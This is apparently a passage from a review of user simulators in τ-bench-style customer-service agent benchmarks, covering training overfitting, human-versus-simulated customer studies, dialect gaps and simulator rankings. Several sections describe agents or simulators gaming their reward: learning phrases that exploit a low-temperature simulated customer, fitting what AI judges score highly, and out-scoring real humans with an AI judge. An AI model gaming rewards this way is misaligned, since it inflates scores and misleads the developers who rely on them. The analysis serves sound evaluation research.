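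*LOGIGEN* contains the clearest experiment on simulator overfitting that uses a τ-bench-style grader. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs on the same subset of the paper's generated tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. The paper then tested both agents on τ²-bench at different points in their training, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1 as the customer. It reports the results as curves, with no table of scores.

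| Customer's temperature in training | Reward in training | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rose faster | Stayed high | Rose, then fell; in retail, it peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply |
| 1.0 | Lower | Stayed stable | Stayed stable or improved, and ended higher than the other agent |

A developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the wrong agent. Testing both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2, the familiar customer, wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the low-temperature agent kept doing well with it while getting worse with GPT-4.1. The agent therefore can't simply have lost its ability to use the tools.

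This probably happens because two kinds of learning raise the reward. Early in training, the agent can gain a lot from skills that help with any customer, such as looking up an order before changing it. Once it has learned most of these, further gains increasingly come from habits that suit the simulated customer it trains with. Those habits can replace more general ones, so the reward keeps rising while performance with other customers falls.

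The simulated customer's temperature determines how reliably a trick works. At 0.1, the customer gives nearly the same reply whenever it gets the same message. A phrase that draws out a hint once will probably do so in most later conversations, and the algorithm will reinforce it each time. At 1.0, the phrase might work in one conversation and fail in the next, so the agent gains more from asking questions that work whatever the reply.

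This account fits the curves, but the curves don't show which habits the agent learned. Finding out would require comparing its conversations from before and after the peak. Repeating the training several times would also help, since reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

### The same customer in training and in the test

The experiment also raises a question about *LOGIGEN*'s main result. Its best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in that test and throughout the agent's training. Most of the 39-point gain is probably real, because training used the safer temperature of 1.0 and the test tasks were new to the agent. But some of it may come from the agent's hundreds of thousands of training conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2, which the starting model had not had. A score with GPT-4.1 as the customer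 would show how much this familiarity contributed to the gain.

The comparison with other companies' models is even less certain. *LOGIGEN* compares its 79.5% with GPT-5's 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's 85.4%, but GPT-4.1 played the customer in GPT-5's test, and Gemini 3 Pro played the customer in its own.

Zhao and colleagues simulated the customer with GPT-4o in training and GPT-4.1 in testing. This is better than using one model for both, although the two come from the same company and may behave similarly. The change didn't eliminate the gains. The table shows the largest model's success rates on τ²-bench, in per cent.

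| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| Cold start only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 |

The agent had trained on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, and τ²-bench uses largely the same ones with revised tools and rules. Telecom was the only new domain, and reinforcement learning by itself added 3.3 points there, compared with 11.4 in retail and 17.5 in airline. Reinforcement learning after the cold start added 9.0 points in telecom, but more than half of that gain recovered points lost in the cold start.

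The smaller gain in telecom more likely comes from the tasks and tools the agent had practised with than from overfitting to the simulated customer, since GPT-4.1 played the customer in all three domains. Measuring that overfitting would require testing the same agent on the same tasks, once with GPT-4o as the customer and once with GPT-4.1.

Developers could guard against this overfitting fairly easily by testing the agent with a second customer model during training and stopping when that score starts to fall. In *LOGIGEN*'s retail runs, this would have meant stopping the low-temperature agent around step 600 to 700. But using the second model to decide when to stop also fits the agent slightly to that model, so the final score should come from a third model that played no part in training or in that decision.

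### More varied and more realistic customers

Raising the temperature varies the simulated customer's wording more than the type of customer. *LOGIGEN* suggests adding variety by having several different models play the customer, giving them personas and letting them interrupt. Shim and colleagues' small model, described earlier, became much better at handling difficult customers after training with simulated ones, but the customers in its tests were also simulated.

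Another approach is to train the simulator on conversations so that it behaves more like a person. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* compared several ways of training a small Gemma model on two tasks, mathematics tutoring and document editing. One version learned from stored conversation histories. Another practised with a live simulator, a Qwen model guided only by a prompt. A third practised with the same Qwen model after the researchers trained it on example conversations.

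| Training | Mathematics (% correct) | Editing (similarity to the target text) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Stored histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Live simulator, prompted | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Live simulator, trained on examples | 91.5 | 34.6 |

This is close to the missing comparison between scripted and live training, though it is outside customer service. In editing, the agent that practised live with the prompted simulator did worse than the agent that learned from stored histories, and worse than an agent with no extra training. Training the simulator on examples more than made up the loss. In mathematics, that training made a difference of only 2.2 points, within the variation between runs.

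The paper attributes the damage to simulators that accept wrong answers or reveal the right one. Its calibrated simulator is meant to behave like a person, but the example conversations came from a larger Qwen model playing the user. The experiment therefore shows that a better simulator can produce a better agent, but it doesn't show that imitating people has this effect.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used human data to train a simulated user. The simulator, also called MIMESIS, is a 9-billion-parameter model that first learned to predict the user's next message from 21.2 million examples. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. The team identified 13 kinds of realistic behaviour in these conversations and trained the simulator to show them in customer-support scenarios. The most common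 was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late in the conversation and not answering a clarifying question.

The team then trained two copies of a Qwen3-8B agent with the same algorithm, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and one with MIMESIS. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents, with nine user models that neither agent had trained with. The scores are averages over the eight environments.

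| User in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | 29.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 |
| Kimi-K3 | 24.51 | 28.21 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | 29.76 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | 29.27 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | 30.67 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | 29.00 |
| Mean | 26.10 | 29.54 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, including GPT-5.6, the successor to the GPT-5.5 model that the other agent had trained with. If only the similarity between training and test customers mattered, the other agent should have had its best chance with GPT-5.6.

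The results for customer service are less impressive. Only one of the eight environments is based on τ-bench, while the others include planning trips, solving puzzles and persuading someone. With Ditto-8B as the customer, the two agents tied on τ-bench at 14.55% (24 of 165 tasks). The agent trained with MIMESIS was ahead in four of the other seven environments and behind in three, so its higher averages don't mean that practising with a realistic customer helped with every kind of task.

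Phan and colleagues also tried giving the agent more feedback. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, and a separate coaching model uses these thoughts to suggest how the agent could have replied better. The suggestions are used only during training. Coaching raised the mean from 29.54 to 31.09 and helped with all nine user models. But on τ-bench with Ditto-8B, the coached agent solved 21 tasks, three fewer than without coaching.

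### A test of trained assistants with people

All nine user models in that comparison are language models, and an agent can do well with several simulators by learning habits that suit simulators in general. If the simulators all answer questions fully and stay patient, testing on more of them won't show how the agent copes with an impatient customer who gives incomplete answers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people take the customer's place in 165 τ-bench tasks and found measurable differences in behaviour.

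In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of training simulator matters to people. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model further trained on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

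They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained with the human-based user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
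| Trained with the human-based user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

AI judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100. Practising with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model by 20 points but had no detectable benefit for people. The researchers also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't practised with.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with role-playing user and personas | Trained with human-based user |
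|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Human-based | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Human-based, trained on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Suh and colleagues suggest that testing across simulators can serve as a practical proxy for testing with people. The table supports this for ranking the assistants, since the one trained with the human-based user came first in every row and also did best with people. But testing across simulators is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 12 points with both unfamiliar simulators, yet people liked it no better than the untrained one. Part of that gain may have come from learning what the AI judges score highly, because the same judges supplied the reward during training.

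In the same study, personas raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained version from 55.4% to 61.3% on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, while the human-based user raised it to 68.4%. A larger, newer model for the role-playing user brought no significant improvement, but a larger human-based user raised the win rate to 75.0%. A developer with some real conversations may therefore gain more by training the simulator on them than by paying for a stronger model to play the customer.

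How far this applies to customer service is uncertain. The participants chose the reply they preferred, whereas a customer-service agent is rewarded for making the right change to a database. The choice between the role-playing and the human-based user made no significant difference on WildBench's mathematics and coding tasks, which tend to have a correct answer. A τ-bench task also has one right outcome, but the agent needs details from the customer to reach it, so the customer's behaviour should matter more than in a coding task.

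Suh and colleagues name τ-bench as a setting for future work. In such a study, people would play customers for two agents trained with different simulators, and the final database would show which agent had done better, without an AI judge.

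## How simulated customers differ from real ones

Two studies published in early 2026 had people play the customer in τ-bench tasks. Each used the same agent, tools and grader for simulated and human customers, so any difference in the agent's success should come from the customer. Both found clear differences, but their results seem to conflict on whether simulated customers make an agent look better or worse than it is.

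### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most of the groups they compared. Each person spent 35 to 40 minutes talking to a GPT-4o agent about four retail tasks. Participants read the simulated customer's instructions with the names and personality traits removed, and opened with a scripted greeting that contained an email address.

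To select tasks by difficulty, the researchers ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, so the selection itself set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%.

The study measures the difference between simulated and human customers as a calibration error:

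**calibration error = Σ w_i × |s_i(human) − s_i(simulated)|**

Here s_i is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time with simulated customers at one level and 39% of the time with people. If a sixth of the human conversations are at that level, the 21-point gap adds 3.5 points to the calibration error.

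| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2 | 15.1 |
| Standard American English, all | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
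| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

With US participants, the agent's average success rate was about five points lower than with simulated customers. The calibration error is three times as large as that gap because it counts differences in both directions, which cancel out in an average. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it never solved with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on the tasks it solved 60% of the time in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates an agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

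### How much of the gap is noise

Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. If GPT-4o solves a task 20% of the time, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, and the study then groups that task with the 0% tasks. Because of regression to the mean, the success rate on tasks in the 0% group will tend to rise in new runs, whether with a person or the same simulator, and the rate on tasks with five successes out of five will tend to fall.

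By a rough calculation, repeating the simulation with the same simulated customer would give a calibration error of about 9 points or more if the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. This is because tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, and those with five successes would average 86%. The observed error with US participants was 15.1 points.

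Regression to the mean could therefore explain nearly half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks. That gap could also go in only one direction, because a success rate can't be below 0%. At the 60% level, regression explains only about three points of the 21-point gap. But that level contains only three tasks, and their average true rate could easily be ten points away from 60%, so this gap is also uncertain.

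The same problem affects a follow-up test. The researchers told the simulated customer to use polite phrases at most once or twice per conversation, then ran the 18 tasks five more times. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the paper takes as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the assumption above, about 11 of 18 tasks would change level even if the five runs were repeated with the same prompt. A fresh set of simulated runs with the original prompt, used only for the comparison and not to sort the tasks, would have settled both questions with little extra work.

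### Dialect, age and country

The differences between groups of people are more convincing, because they don't depend on the simulator. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. After Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English.

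The gap was 8 points among the youngest participants, 12 in the middle group and 19 among those aged 55 and over. The oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English, so its figure is less certain. Differences between countries were small and could be due to chance.

The cause of the dialect gap is harder to identify. Participants reported their own everyday dialect, and one group was all White and the other all Black, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. One clue is that the agent called the right tool with wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group.

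An airline or shop that tests its agent with one simulated customer gets a single score, which was less accurate for some customers than for others. Telling the simulator where its customer comes from didn't reliably help. A prompt with an Indian first name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

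### Another model as the customer

Seshadri and colleagues also kept the GPT-4o agent and changed only the model playing the customer, this time on all 115 retail tasks. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The spread of nearly nine points is too large to be chance variation across the three runs behind each score, and it is larger than the gap between many competing agents. Sonnet 4.5 may follow its instructions better, but it is also recent enough that its training data could have included τ-bench. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

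### The Carnegie Mellon study

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, covers far more tasks. Its 451 US participants worked through all 165 original τ-bench tasks three times with a GPT-5.2 agent, and 31 language models played the same customers. After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey about the agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The paper describes these customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with the human participants. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor instruction-following rather than to realism, since those models also resembled people less on most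 other measures.

To summarise the resemblance, the team created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts:

- **Communication style:** message length, politeness, punctuation and repetition.
- **Information pattern:** how much the customer reveals early, and how many order numbers, emails and similar details it gives per message.
- **Clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions to the agent.
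- **Error reaction:** emotion, accusations and changes of plan.
- **Outcome calibration:** 100 minus the calibration error in points.
- **Evaluative alignment:** how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

Each of the first four parts is an average over several counted features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

**100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)**

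For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite phrase and 49.0% of GPT-4o's did, for a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7.

The table shows some of the results. The first row compares groups of participants with each other.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Calibration error (points) | Survey | Index |
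|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 11.1 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 8.1 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

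DeepSeek-V3.1's overall score on the index was the closest to people's, at 76.0 against 92.7. But a benchmark's users mainly want to know how often the agent would succeed with real customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most accurate success rates, with a calibration error equal to that between groups of people. Its overall score is one of the lowest because it writes so differently from a person, so a developer choosing a simulator by the index would reject it.

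### What simulated customers do differently

In one retail task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier and the agent asked for a name and zip code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The person at one point answered only "I am not sure" and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o needed three.

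Simulated customers also tended to suggest ways around problems. When the agent pulled up the wrong reservation in an airline task, the human participant wrote only "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to go ahead with adding bags to another booking. Across all conversations, GPT-4o proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Some participants complained outright, with phrases such as "This is ridiculous", but simulators rarely did.

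The evidence that simulators show too little frustration is weaker than these examples suggest. In a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers found emotional words in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-4o even overdid the frustration in one case, playing a customer who wondered whether they were "cursed with bad luck today". The human participants were paid to ask about problems that weren't their own, so they had little reason to get angry, and the study probably understates how often real customers do.

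Seshadri and colleagues found some of the same habits. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Conversations and messages were about the same length in both groups, perhaps because everyone had to give an email address in response to the scripted greeting.

Asking a model to behave more like a person had mixed results. The Carnegie Mellon team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, which brought it closer to people. But it expressed doubt in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

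### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the agent did better on average with simulated customers than with people. *Lost in Simulation* found that simulated customers underestimated the agent's success with people on the hardest tasks, but its method of sorting tasks by difficulty makes some underestimate there almost inevitable. The Carnegie Mellon study grouped tasks by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs had much less influence on how a task was grouped.

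It also reports a calibration error of 8.1 points between different groups of participants who did the same tasks with the same agent. The 15.1 points that Seshadri and colleagues report for US participants should therefore be compared with about 8 points rather than zero.

A more serious doubt about both studies is that the participants were playing a part and could get it wrong in ways that a real customer can't. A customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a chair already knows this, but a paid participant has to pick both requests and their conditions out of a dense paragraph. If they overlook one, the agent can do everything they ask and still fail the task.

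Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with humans and 40% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone for 24% and 49%, respectively. Some of the human customers' mistakes were the kind of confusion that real callers show, but others must have come from misreading a task.

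The instructions may also suit language models better than people. τ-bench's developers reworded them until a GPT-4 customer stopped drifting from the intended outcome, but nobody did the same with human readers. A sentence that GPT-4o always interprets as the answer key expects may have a second meaning that occurs to one person in three.

Faulty tasks add uncertainty because both studies used the original versions. A wrong answer key lowers the score with either kind of customer, but an ambiguous instruction can lower it more with one kind than the other. The Carnegie Mellon study is more likely to be affected because it includes all 50 airline tasks, around half of which have known faults.

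The Carnegie Mellon team used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant hadn't played the role properly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, but one of the researchers considered six of those acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject people who were vague or contrary, the remaining participants were easier to serve than the original group.

The true inflation could be smaller or larger than the 14 points between 63.6% and 77.8%. That figure compares people with the most favourable of many simulators, not a typical one. Each study also tested only one agent with people, and both agents are now old. A newer agent might be better at getting the facts out of a confused customer, which would narrow the gap.

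### Passing the test and satisfying the customer

The Carnegie Mellon participants also said whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers bore little relation to the result of the grader's database check. They considered 70.6% of the failing conversations successful, and 33% of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for passes and failures.

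The grader isn't necessarily wrong in these 70.6% of failures, because customers can't see the policy or the database. A participant who receives a refund that the rules forbid will report a success, as will one who forgot half of the instructions and got everything they asked for, but the grader should mark both conversations as failures. Many passes, meanwhile, are refusals. Of the conversations in which participants said that a policy had prevented the agent from helping, 81% passed the database check.

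But the finding limits what a company can learn from a τ-bench score. A company that wants to know whether its customers were content has to ask them, because a simulated customer's ratings are a poor substitute. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the length of the scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as successful.

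### Shoppers and their digital twins

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study outside the τ-bench family, matched each simulated customer to a particular person. Forty people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to look for two products, such as a monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then did the same shopping on the live website as each person's "digital twin", using a description based on a survey of their background, personality and shopping habits.

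People and their simulated twins had broadly similar conversations, averaging 1.9 and 2.1 messages per session respectively and usually opening with the product and the budget. But the twins clicked on more recommended products, asked more follow-up questions, and took their actions in a largely different order. A twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in only one session in 80 (1.3%).

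Sun and colleagues also report close agreement on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. This is weak evidence of similarity because every participant put something in the basket, so a program that always bought the first product it saw would have agreed with them perfectly. The low overlap in products is also hard to interpret, because Amazon sells a great many monitors and the same person might choose a different one a week later.

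In their written feedback, people praised Rufus for its speed but also complained, for example that it had assumed the wrong gender and shown them the wrong clothes. The twins almost never mentioned frustration and kept describing the assistant as efficient and well organised. A company that relied on the twins would have missed the complaint about gender.

### Do simulators still rank agents correctly?

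Simulated customers are still far cheaper than people, and a developer can run the same test every night. Defenders can also argue that the inflated scores they produce hardly matter, because most people read a benchmark to find out which agent is best, and the best agent still comes first if every agent gains ten points.

A benchmark can rank agents in the wrong order if its simulated customers help some agents more than others. An agent that asks few questions does well with a customer who volunteers every detail and badly with one who types only "Daiki Johnson 80273". An agent that asks good questions gains less from a talkative customer, so the two agents' ranking could reverse with real customers.

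The evidence on rankings comes from tasks other than customer service. *SimulatorArena* had 107 people use nine AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing documents, then compared their ratings with those from simulated conversations. For each task, the comparison used 27 average ratings, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each type of document. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put all 27 in the same order. With a simply prompted simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. With a simulator that had a detailed profile of the user, it was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing.

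The better simulator cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation. But its profiles came from the conversations it was meant to reproduce, which a developer testing a new agent wouldn't have. The assistants also ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, and this wide range of ability made them easier to rank correctly.

Newer and larger tests are less favourable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had six simulators replay the users from 351 real sessions with nine agents. In the original sessions, people had worked with agents on web apps, games, designs and similar projects. The researchers then compared the resulting rankings of the agents with one based on how satisfied real users had seemed in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

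The simulator from *SimulatorArena* did best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. With nine agents and no ties, that means it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order, whereas guessing would get 18 right. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely overall but scored only 0.44, or 26 pairs. τ²-bench's simulator scored 33 out of 100 on a broader measure of ranking agreement, compared with 57 for the leader. It was designed to simulate customers with a fixed goal, not people developing a game, so it may well do better in customer service.

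Looking human and ranking agents correctly therefore seem to be different abilities. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found something similar for success rates. It reused 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as an ordinary simulated customer, the success rate differed from the human figure by 21 points. Adding personas designed to be realistic made the customer seem much more natural but increased the error to 34 points. The paper's own method, which learns personas from recorded conversations, reduced the error to 12 points. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, the plain version was within nine points of the human figure, and the paper's method did no better.

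Kantharuban and Mueller say they haven't tested whether better agreement on success rates also preserves the ranking of agents. The two τ-bench studies can't be used to check this either, because each tested only one agent with real people. Simulators plausibly rank customer-service agents correctly, particularly when the agents' scores are far apart, but this remains untested. Many leading agents score within a few points of each other, and changing the customer model can move a score by more than that.

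### Simulators trained to pass as human

Developers could train a language model to be a more convincing customer than an ordinary model is. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulators with Turing-RL, a method based on the Turing test. A small Qwen model reads some of a person's earlier messages and writes its version of that person's next one. A much larger model compares this version with the real message and scores from 1 to 7 how likely it is to be the human one. The small model receives a higher reward for a higher score.

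Scores above 5 earn nothing extra because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. A perfect simulator would fool them half the time. For Reddit comments, people chose the trained model's version 50% of the time, up from 41% before this training. For conversations with chatbots, they chose it 57% of the time.

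The second result may not be an improvement. Before the training, people already chose the model's chat messages 49% of the time, so they couldn't tell the difference. The training then moved the rate away from 50%. The simulator may have learned what people expect a human message to look like, which differs slightly from what people write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can exploit a judge's blind spots. Their participants were also fairly weak judges, usually less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

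A customer in a benchmark also has to pursue a goal for ten or twenty messages, remember its conditions and stop at the right time, whereas this test covered one message at a time. The trained model seemed more human than its earlier version in task-oriented dialogues, but the researchers didn't measure whether it achieved the user's goal. That omission matters because the specialised models in the Carnegie Mellon study were trained to sound like people but were among the least reliable customers.

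*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to rate the assistant as well as write messages. On the *SimulatorArena* conversations, their ratings matched real users' ratings better than prompted models' ratings did. This could eventually help measure satisfaction, although the tests again covered only tutoring and writing.

Realism also conflicts with end-state grading. A realistic customer would sometimes forget a request, change their mind or settle for less, and a good agent would then fail because the end state would not match the answer key. A benchmark with such customers would need answer keys that depend on what the customer said.

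### Checking simulators against people

The more practical option is to keep the simulator and check it regularly against a sample of people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The benchmark's developers would report whether the agents ranked the same with people as in simulation. They would also test the simulator on human conversations they hadn't used to improve it.

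A company launching a model could afford such a check, though not for every small change. If agents succeed with about 64% of people, a ten-point difference between two agents is twice its standard error with about 185 conversations per agent. At the pace of the participants in *Lost in Simulation* and the $20 an hour that *SimulatorArena* paid, those conversations would cost roughly $600 in wages per agent. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many conversations.

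The sample has to be large partly because people differ so much. In 35% of cases where two *SimulatorArena* participants worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. The sample should also include the groups for whom simulation works worst. A sample of only young speakers of Standard American English would have made the simulator in *Lost in Simulation* look better calibrated than it was for most other groups.

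What the check measures also matters. Zhou and colleagues deliberately spoiled their simulated users in ten ways, for example by telling them to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of these faults. Counting polite phrases and short messages doesn't show that a customer accepts whatever it gets. Their own set of measures detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the measures, and a set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures responded to it.

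The simplest and most informative check of a τ-bench-style test would be for its developers to have several agents serve both people and simulated customers on the same corrected tasks, then publish both success rates for each agent. Participants could bring their own requests, such as a real return, instead of memorising a paragraph. That would remove most of the misreading that affects the two existing studies, but someone would have to write each answer key after the conversation, once it was clear what the customer had wanted.
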